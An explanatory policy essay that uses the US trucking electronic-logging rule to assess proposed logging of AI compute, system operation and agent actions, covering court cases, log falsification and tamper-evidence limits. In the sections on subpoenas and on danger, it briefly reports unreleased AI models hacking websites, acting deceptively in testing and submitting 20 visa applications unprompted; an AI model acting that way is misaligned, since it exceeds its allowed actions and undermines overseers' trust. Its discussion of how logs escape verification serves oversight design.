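# Mandatory Activity Logging for AI Systems: Lessons from the Trucking Electronic Logging Rule

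## The trucking rule and three kinds of AI log

Since 18 December 2017, most truck and bus drivers who work across state lines in the United States have had to record their hours with an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the vehicle's engine. It replaced the paper logbook that drivers had filled in by hand since 1938. Governments and researchers now want comparable records for artificial intelligence. Some proposals cover the computing power used to build a model, some cover what an AI system does once people are using it, and some cover what AI agents do in other people's systems. The European Union has written one such duty into law, though it has yet to take effect. The trucking rule has a record of nearly nine years of inspections, cheating and measured results, so it is a reasonable place to look for what goes right and wrong when a law makes people log their own activity.

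### Driving limits and the paper log

In 1935 Congress first gave a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the power to limit truckers' hours. The purpose was, and still is, to reduce crashes caused by tired drivers, as a federal appeals court noted in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (7th Cir. 2016). In 1937 the Commission declared that nobody could be a safe driver without "an opportunity for approximately 8 hours sleep in 24" (quoted in Levinson, *‘Data Driven’ Review*, 2023). The first limits, in 1938, allowed 12 hours of driving and 15 hours on duty in a day and required 9 hours off. These numbers changed little over the next eight decades, as the table of limits in the National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations* (2016) shows.

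The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) now writes and enforces the limits, called hours-of-service rules. According to FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a truck driver may drive for up to 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, but may not drive after the 14th hour since coming on duty. A driver must take a 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving, and must stop driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8. The 14-hour limit may loosen, as FMCSA plans pilot programs for 2027 that would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock or divide their sleeper rest differently, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026).

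Regulators limit truck drivers' working time because they can count it, and they use it as a stand-in for fatigue, which nobody can measure at the roadside. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers*, from 2020, points out that fatigue has no convenient marker like blood alcohol for drunkenness. One estimate is that tired drivers are involved in up to 20% of truck and bus crashes, but a National Academies panel found too little information to support any reliable figure. A rule also cannot make drivers sleep during their hours off.

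The rules divide a driver's day into four duty statuses: driving; on duty but not driving, which includes loading the truck; in the sleeper berth; and off duty. To keep count of the hours, the driver notes each change of status on a form called the record of duty status, traditionally a sheet of paper. Drivers kept their copies for seven days and then gave them to the carrier (the trucking company), which held them for six months. Officials could ask to see them during a roadside inspection or an audit of the carrier. A driver who had broken the limits or kept inaccurate records risked an out-of-service order, which forbids the driver to continue for a set time.

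Drivers could falsify paper logs because they wrote every entry themselves. Suppose a driver comes on duty at 6 a.m. and a warehouse keeps the truck waiting for four hours. The 14-hour window still closes at 8 p.m., which leaves at most ten hours for driving. On paper, the driver could record an 8 a.m. start, drive until 9 p.m., and show an inspector a log with only legal totals. An inspector who doubted the log had to find another document, such as an expense or toll receipt, showing that the truck had been somewhere else.

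Drivers also had a reason to do this. Carriers typically pay long-haul drivers by the mile, so drivers often earn nothing for hours at a loading dock and earn more for extra hours on the road. Some drivers told researchers that they could not meet their dispatchers' schedules legally, and Levinson counts employers and customers among those who got around the rules. Truckers called the logbooks "comic books". In surveys that the Congressional Research Service cites, between 40% and 75% of drivers admitted to violations. The range is wide because the surveys defined a violation differently, so the figures show that cheating was common but not exactly how common. *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), quotes Anthony Foxx, then Secretary of Transportation, calling the paper logs "virtually impossible to verify". IIHS had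 been petitioning for automatic recorders since 1986.

### The electronic logging device

In 2012, after courts had struck down earlier attempts, Congress ordered FMCSA to require electronic logs, and the agency issued its rule in December 2015. An ELD connects to the engine's control module, often through the diagnostic port. It automatically records driving time, the truck's approximate location and the identity of the logged-in driver. From 18 December 2017, the rule required every driver who had to keep a record of duty status to use an ELD, with some exceptions, but it did not change the limits on driving. The Seventh Circuit put the number of drivers at an estimated 3.5 million, while IIHS put it at 3 million.

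Under the rule, a device now records driving automatically when the truck moves. When the truck is parked, the engine cannot show whether the driver is unloading freight or asleep, so the driver still enters that by hand. FMCSA (2015) said in the text accompanying the rule that the devices monitor driving periods very well, but that carriers must still keep supporting documents to verify work done while parked, such as bills of lading, dispatch records and expense receipts, up to eight for each day. An ELD log therefore combines machine measurements with driver reports.

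The measured part of the log depends on an independent signal, a measurement that the logged party neither writes nor can easily change. Engine motion is a very good one because a truck has a single engine and cannot haul freight 600 miles without running it. It also closely tracks what the law restricts, since a moving truck has somebody driving it. How far an AI log can be trusted depends largely on whether it has a comparable signal.

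### Three kinds of AI log

A compute log records who used computing power ("compute"), how much they used, and on which chips. It typically covers a training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model from data. If a developer rented several thousand specialised chips from a cloud company for three months, the company's log would show the customer, the chips, and the hours each one ran. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers report and help with enforcement, under a scheme that the US Department of Commerce would strengthen. The scheme would apply only to the most advanced models, leaving ordinary cloud customers unaffected.

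A system log records the operation of one AI system, such as its inputs, outputs and faults, and the system's provider or user keeps it. For each application, the log of a tool that ranks job applicants might hold the documents the tool received, the score it gave, the model version and the time. The European Union's AI Act requires logging of this kind for systems it classes as high-risk, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) works through what the Act asks of hiring tools built on large language models. Article 12 of the Act says that high-risk systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The reasons in the Act's preamble include tracing how a system behaved and verifying that it complies with the law. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028,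 according to ComplexDiscovery, a publication on legal evidence.

An agent log records the actions that an AI agent takes through tools and outside services, and ties them to an identity. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as producing text. *Mandato* (2026) lists booking, paying, filing, signing and modifying records among the things agents now do. For a payment, a useful entry would hold the payment details, the time, the approver and the outcome, which is roughly what a standard from the software-security group OWASP calls for. For a change to a code file, the entry might name the software involved. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which quotes the OWASP standard, gives an example of a code change that carries the names of the coding program (Cursor), the agent running inside it and the underlying model (Claude Opus 4.8). Some definitions are much broader. In *Incident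 Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), an activity log covers all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including those of the components around the model.

Agent logs differ from system logs mainly in how many steps they have to connect. A hiring tool's log can treat each decision separately. An agent may search a database, hand part of the job to a second agent and then place an order with a shop, so its log has to reconstruct a chain of decisions and actions, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out. Several organisations may hold pieces of that chain. The EU's AI Act gives little help with the format, since it does not specify a log for an agent's session.

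### What plays the engine's part

Of the three kinds of AI log, compute logs are the most similar to trucking logs. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. When a developer rents the chips, a separate company, the cloud provider, measures their use, and it has its own reason to count correctly because it bills the developer. But a developer that owns its data centre does its own counting, unless somebody else installs a meter there. Computing power is also only a proxy for how capable or dangerous a model may be, as driving time is for fatigue, so regulators can misjudge a model even when its compute log is accurate.

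System logs have the least outside evidence to check them against. The hiring tool's own software writes the record in the operator's own database, and scoring an applicant involves no physical event, like a truck's engine running, that could confirm it. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* gives the outsider's question as "can I believe this one without believing you", and argues that almost all agent logging fails to answer it. The same doubt applies to a hiring tool. Applicants do have copies of what they sent and of the rejection they received. Like a trucker's receipts, these can expose a missing or misdated entry, but they cannot show what score the tool gave or why.

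Whether an agent's log can be checked against an outside record depends on the action. A payment leaves a record at the bank, which has no stake in making the agent look good. That record shows that money moved, much as engine data shows that a truck moved, but it may not show which agent sent the money or on whose instructions. A change to a file on the operator's own computers may leave no record anywhere else.

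One proposed remedy is to build the independent signal into the hardware. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an ordinary agent log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves. It proposes adding a measurement that the operator did not write, taken from a protected part of the computer, vouched for by the chip maker and read by an independent party. This would establish that the log came from the stated machine, but not that its entries are complete or true, and the proposal still relies on the ordinary log to record who authorised what. Cryptography has a similar limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log, in which later changes to an entry can be detected, but if an intruder takes over the machine and cuts off the most recent entries, only a copy stored elsewhere will reveal the loss.

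### Flight recorders and truck logs

No published AI proposal appears to be modeled on the trucking rule or on the tachograph, the recorder that European law requires in large trucks. The usual comparison is with aircraft. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, likens AI audit tools to aviation "black boxes". An opinion article in Fortune called for a "flight data recorder" for AI systems. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for agent activity logs, cites the US regulation on flight recorders. Comparing AI logs with truck logs therefore judges these proposals from outside, and their proponents may well think aircraft are a better comparison.

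Some AI logs are like flight recorders, which investigators open after something has gone wrong. An agent log kept to help people reconstruct an accident is one example. But several AI logs are supposed to show that somebody is obeying a rule week after week, even when nothing has gone wrong. The AI Act's preamble includes that purpose, and a compute log would have little other use. Truck logs serve the same purpose. Inspectors read them routinely, and they cover millions of people, many of whom would earn more if their logs were wrong. Developers racing to train a model, or companies defending a hiring decision, may have a similar incentive to keep inaccurate logs.

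The trucking rule raises six questions that anyone drafting or judging an AI logging rule should be able to answer. The next six sections each develop one question from the trucking record, and later sections apply the questions to the three kinds of AI log.

1. What legal authority supports the rule, and which objections must it survive?
2. What does the log record, and who must keep one?
3. Who checks that the recorder works?
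4. How can people falsify the log, and how would an inspector find out?
5. Who holds the records, and what else may they use them for?
6. Does the rule reduce the harm that prompted it, or only the violations that show up in the log?

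## Opposition, lawsuits and the legal basis for mandatory logging

In 1995 Congress told regulators to look into automated recorders for trucks, but most truckers did not have to use one until 22 years later. In the meantime, courts annulled two of the agency's rules on driving limits and one on recorders, each time for much the same reason: the agency had skipped a step that the law required. The rule that finally survived did so largely because Congress had by then explicitly ordered it.

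### From a suggestion to an order

In 1995 Congress told the Federal Highway Administration, which then oversaw the hours-of-service rules, to open a rulemaking on driver fatigue. The list of topics included "automated and tamper-proof recording devices," sleep and fitness for duty. The highway agency never acted, and the task passed to FMCSA. In May 2000 FMCSA, which had concluded that falsified logbooks were widespread, proposed replacing truckers' logbooks with electronic on-board recorders. These forerunners of the ELD recorded data that drivers could not edit.

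The final rule of April 2003 changed the driving limits but dropped the recorders "at this time". FMCSA said it did not know what they would cost or achieve, since few were on sale and it had tested none. It feared that inspectors would have to learn a different readout for each maker's device. It also cited drivers who saw recorders as a "direct assault on their dignity and privacy".

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued the agency over its new rule on drivers' hours and won. In *Public Citizen v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2004), the D.C. Circuit annulled the rule because FMCSA had ignored its effect on drivers' health, which a statute required it to consider. The court also called the agency's reasoning about recorders "probably flawed". Congress had told FMCSA to deal with recorders, which the court took to mean at least gathering evidence on their costs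 and benefits. Carriers had been free to use recorders for more than 15 years, so FMCSA could have tested some on the road, and the court called its lack of knowledge "willful". If Congress told an agency to consider AI logs, the agency could lose a case the same way by arguing that nobody yet knows what the logs would achieve.

In 2007, FMCSA next proposed requiring recorders only at carriers where two reviews within two years each found violations in more than 10% of the records checked. In *Agency Fails to Require Electronic Recorders in All Trucks* (2007), Public Citizen's president, Joan Claybrook, called this "a very weak standard". Under the stricter final rule of 2010, a single failed review would require a carrier to put recorders in every truck for two years. According to the agency, carriers that failed one review had a crash rate 40% above the average.

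The owner-operators' association OOIDA and three drivers challenged the 2010 rule before the agency had applied it to anyone. FMCSA argued that they could not sue until it had ordered recorders into their own trucks. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in *Owner Operator Independent Drivers Association Inc v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2011), because the threat of an order was meant to change drivers' behaviour immediately. The court added that a driver who had never broken a rule would need a recorder if 11 of the carrier's 100 drivers had. AI developers could likewise expect to be able to challenge a logging rule before any inspection.

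The case depended on a 1988 statute, under which any rule requiring monitoring devices on trucks had to "ensure that the devices are not used to harass vehicle operators", although carriers could use the devices to monitor productivity. If a recorder sends data to the office while the truck is moving, a dispatcher can see that a tired driver has two legal driving hours left and press him to use them. OOIDA and the Teamsters union had both raised this problem in their comments on the proposal. FMCSA responded with only one sentence, saying it had taken the requirement into account throughout the rule.

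The judges asked where the agency drew the line between monitoring productivity and harassment, how often carriers already harassed drivers, and what would stop carriers from using recorders to do it. They suggested comparing carriers that used recorders with carriers that did not. FMCSA's lawyer told them that the devices would serve only to monitor productivity, which contradicted the agency's statement that it wanted them for safety, not productivity. The lawyers also cited the agency's privacy study, but the court held that privacy and harassment are different. A dispatcher can harass a driver with data that no outsider ever sees.

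The court annulled the rule in August 2011 and did not decide OOIDA's other two arguments, on costs and on the Fourth Amendment. OOIDA's president, Jim Johnston, called it "a fantastic decision" that left room for further challenges, according to Jones's *Court tosses EOBR regulation on harassment argument* (2011). FMCSA chose to rewrite the rule instead of appealing, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Will Rewrite EOBR Rule to Address Court's Concerns* (2011).

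In 2012, Congress ordered the Secretary of Transportation to require ELDs in most interstate commercial vehicles. The same section required the department to prevent harassment, consider drivers' privacy, protect the confidentiality of the data and ensure that enforcement officers used the data only to enforce the hours-of-service rules. FMCSA had already proposed in February 2011 to extend recorders to nearly every driver who kept a log, but the statute gave it an instruction it could cite in court. The agency's next draft, published for comment in FMCSA (2014), devoted a chapter to harassment, with an express ban, a complaint procedure, higher penalties and a mute function.

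### Two trucking associations, two views

The final rule came out in December 2015, and the industry split over it. The American Trucking Associations (ATA) called it "historic" and said it "will change the trucking industry – for the better – forever". OOIDA said the rule could have the "single largest, most negative impact on the industry" of anything FMCSA had done. The law firm McGuireWoods (2015) quoted both press releases and noted that OOIDA immediately went to court.

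The split probably had much to do with business size. A carrier that already obeyed the limits stood to gain if its competitors could no longer promise faster deliveries by cheating. A large fleet could also spread the cost of training and office systems over many trucks. OOIDA represented drivers who own their trucks, and FMCSA's 2014 figures include 158,000 for-hire carriers with only one truck. The agency estimated the cost of a mid-priced system at $495 per truck per year, in a range from $165 to $832.

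Besides objecting to the cost, OOIDA argued that electronic monitoring does nothing for safety, that the rule was arbitrary, and that it violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, as Dills reported in *OOIDA hits FMCSA with lawsuit to block ELD mandate* (2016). The association also said that the agency had "provided no proof of their claims", according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *OOIDA Challenges ELD Mandate as Unconstitutional* (2016).

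### Four arguments about the statute

OOIDA and two drivers, Mark Elrod and Richard Pingel, made five arguments to the Seventh Circuit, which rejected all of them on 31 October 2016. Four of the arguments concerned what Congress had asked for in 2012.

Congress had called for a device that records a driver's duty status "accurately and automatically", and OOIDA objected that drivers could still falsify the hours they enter by hand. The judges replied that a fully automatic device would need constant video or some kind of body sensor to tell whether a driver in a parked truck was resting or doing paperwork, and they called such monitoring "breathtakingly invasive". Congress had also taken its wording from the 2010 rule, whose recorders had the same limitation, and had asked the agency to consider privacy in the same section of the law. The court did not dispute that drivers could falsify their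 entries, but in effect it held that Congress had accepted this gap to avoid watching drivers around the clock.

OOIDA also argued that the rule did too little to protect drivers from harassment. Under FMCSA's definition, a carrier harasses a driver when it uses ELD information in a way that it knows, or should know, will lead the driver to break the hours limits or to drive while ill, tired or otherwise impaired. OOIDA wanted the definition to cover every form of harassment. The court accepted the narrower definition under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court precedent that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. FMCSA had also done much of what the 2011 judges found missing. It had held listening sessions, surveyed drivers and carriers, required devices to keep the original record after an edit, and adopted two of OOIDA's proposals, the ban on harassment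 and the complaint process.

OOIDA also challenged the agency's comparison of costs and benefits. The challenge failed mainly because the 2012 statute required the devices regardless of such a comparison. The judges also found the agency's studies adequate. One drew on 8,545 roadside inspections at five carriers that already used electronic monitoring, and the agency also predicted fewer crashes. OOIDA had not disputed FMCSA's estimates of the rule's cost or of the savings on paperwork, and those savings alone exceeded the cost. In the 2014 draft, the savings were only slightly larger than the costs, at $1,638 million a year against $1,579 million, and most of them came from time that drivers would no longer spend filling in forms. Most AI logs would not replace a paper form, so an agency without an outright order from Congress would have to justify them by the harm they prevent, which is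 much harder to estimate.

The remaining statutory argument was that FMCSA had done too little to keep drivers' data confidential. The judges found the protections sufficient because drivers and carriers, rather than the agency, would store the data, existing privacy laws already governed what the agency could release, and the agency had promised to redact personal information from public files. They contrasted this with the agency's single sentence in 2010.

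### Inspection without a warrant

OOIDA's constitutional argument matters most for AI. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and courts normally treat a warrantless search of a home or business as unreasonable. They make an exception for "pervasively regulated" industries, on the theory that people who enter such a business accept government inspection. By 2016 the Supreme Court had recognised four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It had declined to include hotels or interstate business in general.

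The Seventh Circuit held that trucking fell within the warrant exception for pervasively regulated industries, without deciding whether the ELD rule imposed a search. It considered the industry's history, the breadth of its regulation and its danger. Federal law had limited truckers' hours since 1935, and other rules covered driver qualifications, vehicle parts, repairs, accident reports and hazardous cargo. Large trucks can also kill people. At least six other federal appeals courts had already reached the same conclusion about trucking.

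An industry's place in the category does not make every inspection lawful. Under *New York v. Burger*, the Supreme Court's junkyard case of 1987, warrantless inspections must also pass a three-part test:

1. A substantial government interest must lie behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to further the scheme.
3. The inspection program must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell the owner that the search has a basis in law and a defined scope, and it must limit the inspecting officer's discretion.

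The government's interest was highway safety. The court found inspections necessary because paper logs were widely falsified and drivers reported that carriers had pressed them to alter entries. It added that officers had read paper logs without a warrant for generations. The judges reasoned that the search takes place when an officer reads the log, not when the device collects the data, so a more accurate log did not make the search less reasonable.

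Limits written into the rule and the statute took the place of a warrant. Under the regulations, drivers and carriers have notice that officials may inspect ELD data, but officers get no power to search the rest of the truck. The device records at set moments, such as when duty status changes and once an hour while driving, and gives the truck's position only to within about a mile. Congress had required FMCSA to make sure that officers used the data only to enforce the hours rules, and the agency had issued a memorandum to that effect in December 2015.

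OOIDA then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the rule actually provided a substitute for a warrant at the state and federal levels, according to FreightWaves' *OOIDA asks Supreme Court to review ELD mandate case*. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, leaving the challenge at what the law firm Holland & Knight (2017) called "a dead end". The refusal settled the dispute for truckers but was not a ruling on the merits, so the Court has never approved the inspection of electronic truck logs.

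### Would the same reasoning cover AI companies?

The closest Supreme Court precedent for an AI log may be *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and show the register to police on demand. The Court struck down the duty to show it on demand, because a hotel owner had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before facing a penalty, but left in place the duty to keep the register.

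Hotels did not qualify as a pervasively regulated industry, partly because of the kind of regulation they had historically faced. The Seventh Circuit explained, when it distinguished truckers from hotels, that the old laws requiring inns to accept all paying guests had nothing to do with inspecting registers. Running a hotel also does not pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

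AI developers have a shorter history of regulation than hotels did. Rules specific to AI models date almost entirely from the last few years, whereas truckers had been showing their logs to officials for decades when the court ruled in 2016. Cloud companies have been in business longer than AI developers, but they have never faced anything like roadside inspections. A court that gave history much weight would probably refuse to treat either industry as pervasively regulated.

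The government's better argument is danger, at least for companies that build the most advanced models. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) refers to multiple incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively in testing. Government lawyers could argue that such work is inherently hazardous, like mining. That argument would be harder to make about a cloud company that mostly hosts online shops and payroll systems, and harder still about an employer that uses a hiring tool. The Supreme Court has refused to put all interstate business in the category, so Congress could hardly put every company that uses AI there. The question would arise separately for each organisation that holds part of an agent's logs, and a bank is much closer to a trucking company in this respect than a small software firm is.

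The content of AI logs is a further difficulty, because the trucking judges relied on how little an ELD records. A system log might hold job applicants' documents or users' private conversations, and an inspector free to read all of it would have far more discretion than an officer checking driving hours. Compute logs pose less difficulty because they record the customer, the chips and the hours but none of the customer's data. An AI rule could similarly limit inspectors by letting them routinely see times, model versions and fault reports but requiring a court order for the content.

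Under *Patel*, drafters could also avoid relying on the exception by giving the company a chance to contest each demand before it must comply. This would not work at the roadside, because the truck and its driver would be gone before anyone ruled, but it could work for a data centre, which stays where it is. Somebody could alter the log during the challenge, though a tamper-evident log with a copy held elsewhere would reduce that risk.

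The 2016 decision is also a weaker guide to statutory wording now. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* still stand, so FMCSA's definition of harassment is safe. The judges' reading of "automatically" would probably survive even without *Chevron*, since they said they would have reached it without deferring to the agency. An agency writing an AI logging rule today would have no such protection if Congress told it to require logs of "incidents" or "agents" without defining those words. Congress can define the terms itself or expressly give the agency power to define them.

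### Subpoenas under existing powers

The US government has already asked AI companies for records without a logging statute. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, told companies to report and fix security incidents involving their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The task force called reporting a national security obligation, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. If no statute authorizes the order, a company that ignored it could argue in court that it had broken no law.

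The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a firmer legal basis, because Congress long ago gave it power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi reported. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

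In the latest reported step, on 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson said that people at other AI companies, whom they did not name, had received similar demands, and the agency has said it will subpoena more organisations (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned investors that the probe could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

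Subpoenas avoid the problem in *Patel*, since the FTC needs a court order to compel a company that refuses. But they can't recover what a model did during an incident if nobody recorded it. The FTC's authority also covers a company that misled customers about its safeguards much more easily than a training run for a model that no customer has used. A settlement could require one company to keep better records, but that would resemble the 2010 trucking rule, which applied only to carriers already in trouble with regulators and would have collected no comparable records from the rest.

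### What a statute has to settle

For a US rule, the first of the six questions is whether a statute names the log, states its purpose, and limits who may inspect it and for what. The 2012 trucking statute did all of this. If the Commerce Department used its general powers to require logs from cloud companies, it would have to find the authority for the log, its purpose and the limits on inspection elsewhere, and opponents could sue before the first record was due.

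## What the device records and who must have one

Congress left FMCSA to work out how a device in a truck cab could log hours accurately and automatically. The agency wrote a long technical standard, Appendix A to Subpart B of Part 395 of the federal trucking regulations, which specifies which entries the device makes automatically, which ones the driver makes, and who may change them afterwards. Other parts of the regulations exempt several groups of drivers from using a device.

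### One day in the log

The current regulations, in eCFR's *Hours of Service of Drivers*, still include a sample day from the era of paper logs. A driver reports for work at 6 a.m. in Richmond, Virginia, helps load, and leaves for Newark, New Jersey, at 7:30. With an ELD, the same day would go as follows.

The driver logs in to an account that the carrier has set up with the driver's licence number, then selects "on-duty not driving" to record the time spent loading. The device records the date, time, location, odometer miles and engine hours with that selection. Neither the driver nor the carrier can adjust its clock. A driver who did some of the loading before reaching the cab adds that time afterwards, and the device marks it as entered by the driver.

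The device makes a separate entry when the engine starts. It changes the status to driving once the truck's speed passes a threshold of at most 5 miles per hour. It reads the speed from the engine's control module. FMCSA's *Technical FAQ's* (2018), the agency's guidance for device makers, rules out using GPS for this. While the truck keeps moving, the device adds an entry whenever an hour passes without one, so this driver's log would get one at about 8:30.

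At 9 a.m. the driver has a minor accident in Fredericksburg and spends half an hour with the police. The log still shows driving at first. After five minutes without movement, the device prompts the driver to confirm that status or choose another. If the driver doesn't respond within a minute, it switches to on-duty not driving. The device logs rest only when the driver selects it, so a driver who ignores the prompt is not recorded as resting.

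At noon the driver reaches the company's terminal in Baltimore and has lunch while mechanics repair the tractor. The engine data would look the same if the driver were helping the mechanics, so the log shows whatever the driver selects. The log also depends on the driver's selection during a delivery in Philadelphia and nearly two hours in the sleeper berth at Cherry Hill, New Jersey. When the truck leaves Cherry Hill, the device ends the sleeper-berth entry and resumes recording driving. The driver finishes the paperwork in Newark, goes off duty at 8 p.m. and presses "Agree" under a statement that the day's entries are true.

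The truck was moving for 7¾ of the 14 hours between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m., and the driver selected the status for the other 6¼. The 11-hour driving limit is therefore measured from engine data. The 14-hour window depends on the driver reporting honestly when work began, and the weekly limits include parked work, which the driver also reports. The rule on supporting documents partly makes up for this reliance on the driver. A carrier with more than eight documents for a day must keep the ones with the earliest and latest times, which can expose a false start or finish.

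### Personal use and yard moves

A driver can also move the truck without logging any driving. Before setting off, the driver can select "off duty" and mark the trip as personal use, or select "on-duty not driving" and mark it as a yard move (a short move around a depot). That status stays until the driver ends the setting.

The standard requires less detail for personal trips, to protect the driver's privacy. The device records location only to within about 10 miles, instead of the usual one, and leaves out mileage and engine hours except when the engine starts or stops. An inspector can use the start and stop readings to work out how far the truck went, but not exactly where.

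The yard-move and personal-use settings are off by default, and the carrier has to switch them on for each driver. A driver who uses either one must also type a note. The yard-move setting turns off when the engine stops, and the personal-use setting stays on after a restart only if the driver confirms it. These checks are fairly weak, since a carrier may gain from the extra miles as much as the driver does. Engine data can show that the truck moved, but the record of whether the trip was personal depends on the driver's word.

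### Who can change an entry

The device allows different changes depending on where an entry came from:

| Entry | Who makes it | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Engine on or off, hourly record, login, malfunction | Device | None |
| Driving time | Device | Nobody may shorten it, with narrow exceptions |
| Identity of the driver | Driver, by logging in | Only for unclaimed driving, or for two drivers sharing a truck |
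| On duty, off duty, sleeper berth | Driver, with the device's stamp | Driver may edit, with a note |
| Personal use, yard move | Driver, if the carrier allows it | Driver may correct a forgotten selection, with a note |

When someone edits an entry, the device keeps the original, marks it as inactive and includes both versions in the file that an inspector receives. It also numbers entries in sequence, so a deletion should leave a gap. Each status entry also carries a check value, which the device calculates from the entry using a short published formula with no secret key. The value will reveal a damaged file, but anyone able to rewrite the entry could also recalculate the value.

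A carrier can propose edits only after the driver has submitted the day's log, and an edit takes effect only if the driver accepts it and certifies the log again. If the driver refuses, the rejected proposal stays on the record. FMCSA said in 2015 that limiting edits and permanently keeping the original would protect drivers' logs from manipulation. That protection matters most to employees, whose carriers had sometimes pressed them to alter paper logs. It is much weaker when one person is both driver and carrier, because the agency's guidance allows an owner-operator to hold both a driver's account and an office account, and so to propose an edit from the office account and approve it from the driver's.

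The regulations and the guidance disagree about whether drivers may shorten their recorded driving time. Appendix A lets drivers move driving time to another account in only two cases, when nobody had claimed it or when it was recorded under the wrong one of two drivers sharing a truck. The guidance also lets drivers shorten it if they forgot to select personal use or yard move, although elsewhere it says that no edit may reduce the total. Under the looser reading, a driver who has run past the limit could relabel the last hour as personal use. The original record would remain, but an inspector would have to notice it and doubt the driver's explanation to catch the change.

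### Driving with nobody logged in

The device can detect from the engine that the truck is moving, but not who is driving. If nobody has logged in, it warns the driver to stop and log in, and records the driving under an account labelled "Unidentified Driver". The next driver to log in must claim or reject those hours. The carrier must then assign any unclaimed hours to the right driver or explain in writing why they are unclaimed, and must keep the record for six months.

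When no one is logged in, the device records driving under an "unidentified driver" account. Without this account, a driver could hide hours by not logging in. Once unclaimed driving passes 30 minutes in a day, a warning stays on for that day and the next seven for every driver who uses the device, unless the total falls to 15 minutes or less. Inspectors also receive a separate report of the unclaimed driving.

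Some ELDs consist of a box attached to the engine and an app on the driver's phone or tablet. A driver who leaves the phone or tablet at home breaks the rule by driving without a complete ELD. According to FMCSA's guidance, the maker can choose whether the box keeps recording in that case. If a driver unplugs the box and later reconnects it, the device must report the jump in the odometer as a malfunction. The report reveals the missing miles, but not the driver's name or the hours.

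During a malfunction, the driver keeps paper logs. The carrier has eight days to fix the device and can ask FMCSA for longer. A login proves only that somebody used the account, so drivers can use borrowed or invented identities, as discussed in the section on falsification.

### Accuracy and intrusion

FMCSA deliberately left a gap in what the log records automatically. Requiring more automatic entries would have meant constant video or body sensors, which the Seventh Circuit judges thought Congress had not wanted.

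Under the technical standard, the device may set a driver's status by itself only to record driving and to switch to on-duty status after a stop. If software recognised from location data that the truck was at a loading dock, it could only suggest a change of status for the driver to accept or reject. The device must be able to find its position at least every five miles, but it stores that position only when it makes an entry.

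Drivers avoid being watched while they rest, but the public gets a weaker record of that rest. This is a loss for safety, because fatigue depends on sleep as well as driving hours. Even a camera could not fully prove that a driver had slept, since drivers can lie awake in the berth.

### Drivers who need no device

The exemption with the clearest published reasoning covers short-haul drivers, who stay within 150 air miles (about 173 road miles) of their base and finish work there within 14 hours. They don't keep a record of duty status, so they don't need an ELD. Instead, their carrier records when they start and finish and how many hours they work.

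FMCSA considered covering short-haul drivers too. It estimated that a rule for every driver subject to the driving limits would prevent 2,217 crashes and save 31 lives a year, compared with 1,844 crashes and 26 lives for the rule it adopted. The wider rule would have cost about $444 million more each year and added only about $115 million in benefits. Paperwork savings were the same under both rules, since short-haul drivers had no logbooks to replace.

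This reasoning is sound if the estimates are right, but the exemption leaves very little outside evidence of short-haul drivers' hours. Their time records do not show driving time, although the 11-hour limit still applies to them, and their carriers are also exempt from keeping supporting documents. Nobody appears to have measured how often these drivers exceed the limit.

Drivers who need a log on no more than 8 days in any 30 may keep it on paper, which suits short-haul drivers who occasionally make a longer trip. Drivers who are delivering the vehicle they drive may also use paper logs. For both groups, the carrier's supporting documents must include toll receipts, which carriers need not keep for drivers with ELDs.

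Farm loads have a broader exemption. During planting and harvest seasons, which each state defines, the driving limits themselves do not apply to trucks carrying crops or farm supplies within 150 air miles of where the load came from. Livestock loads have a similar exemption within 150 air miles of their destination. The definition of farm goods includes produce "at risk of perishing", which suggests the exemption is meant to prevent spoilage. Because these drivers may legally work hours that would be a violation elsewhere, a better recorder would not prevent those hours.

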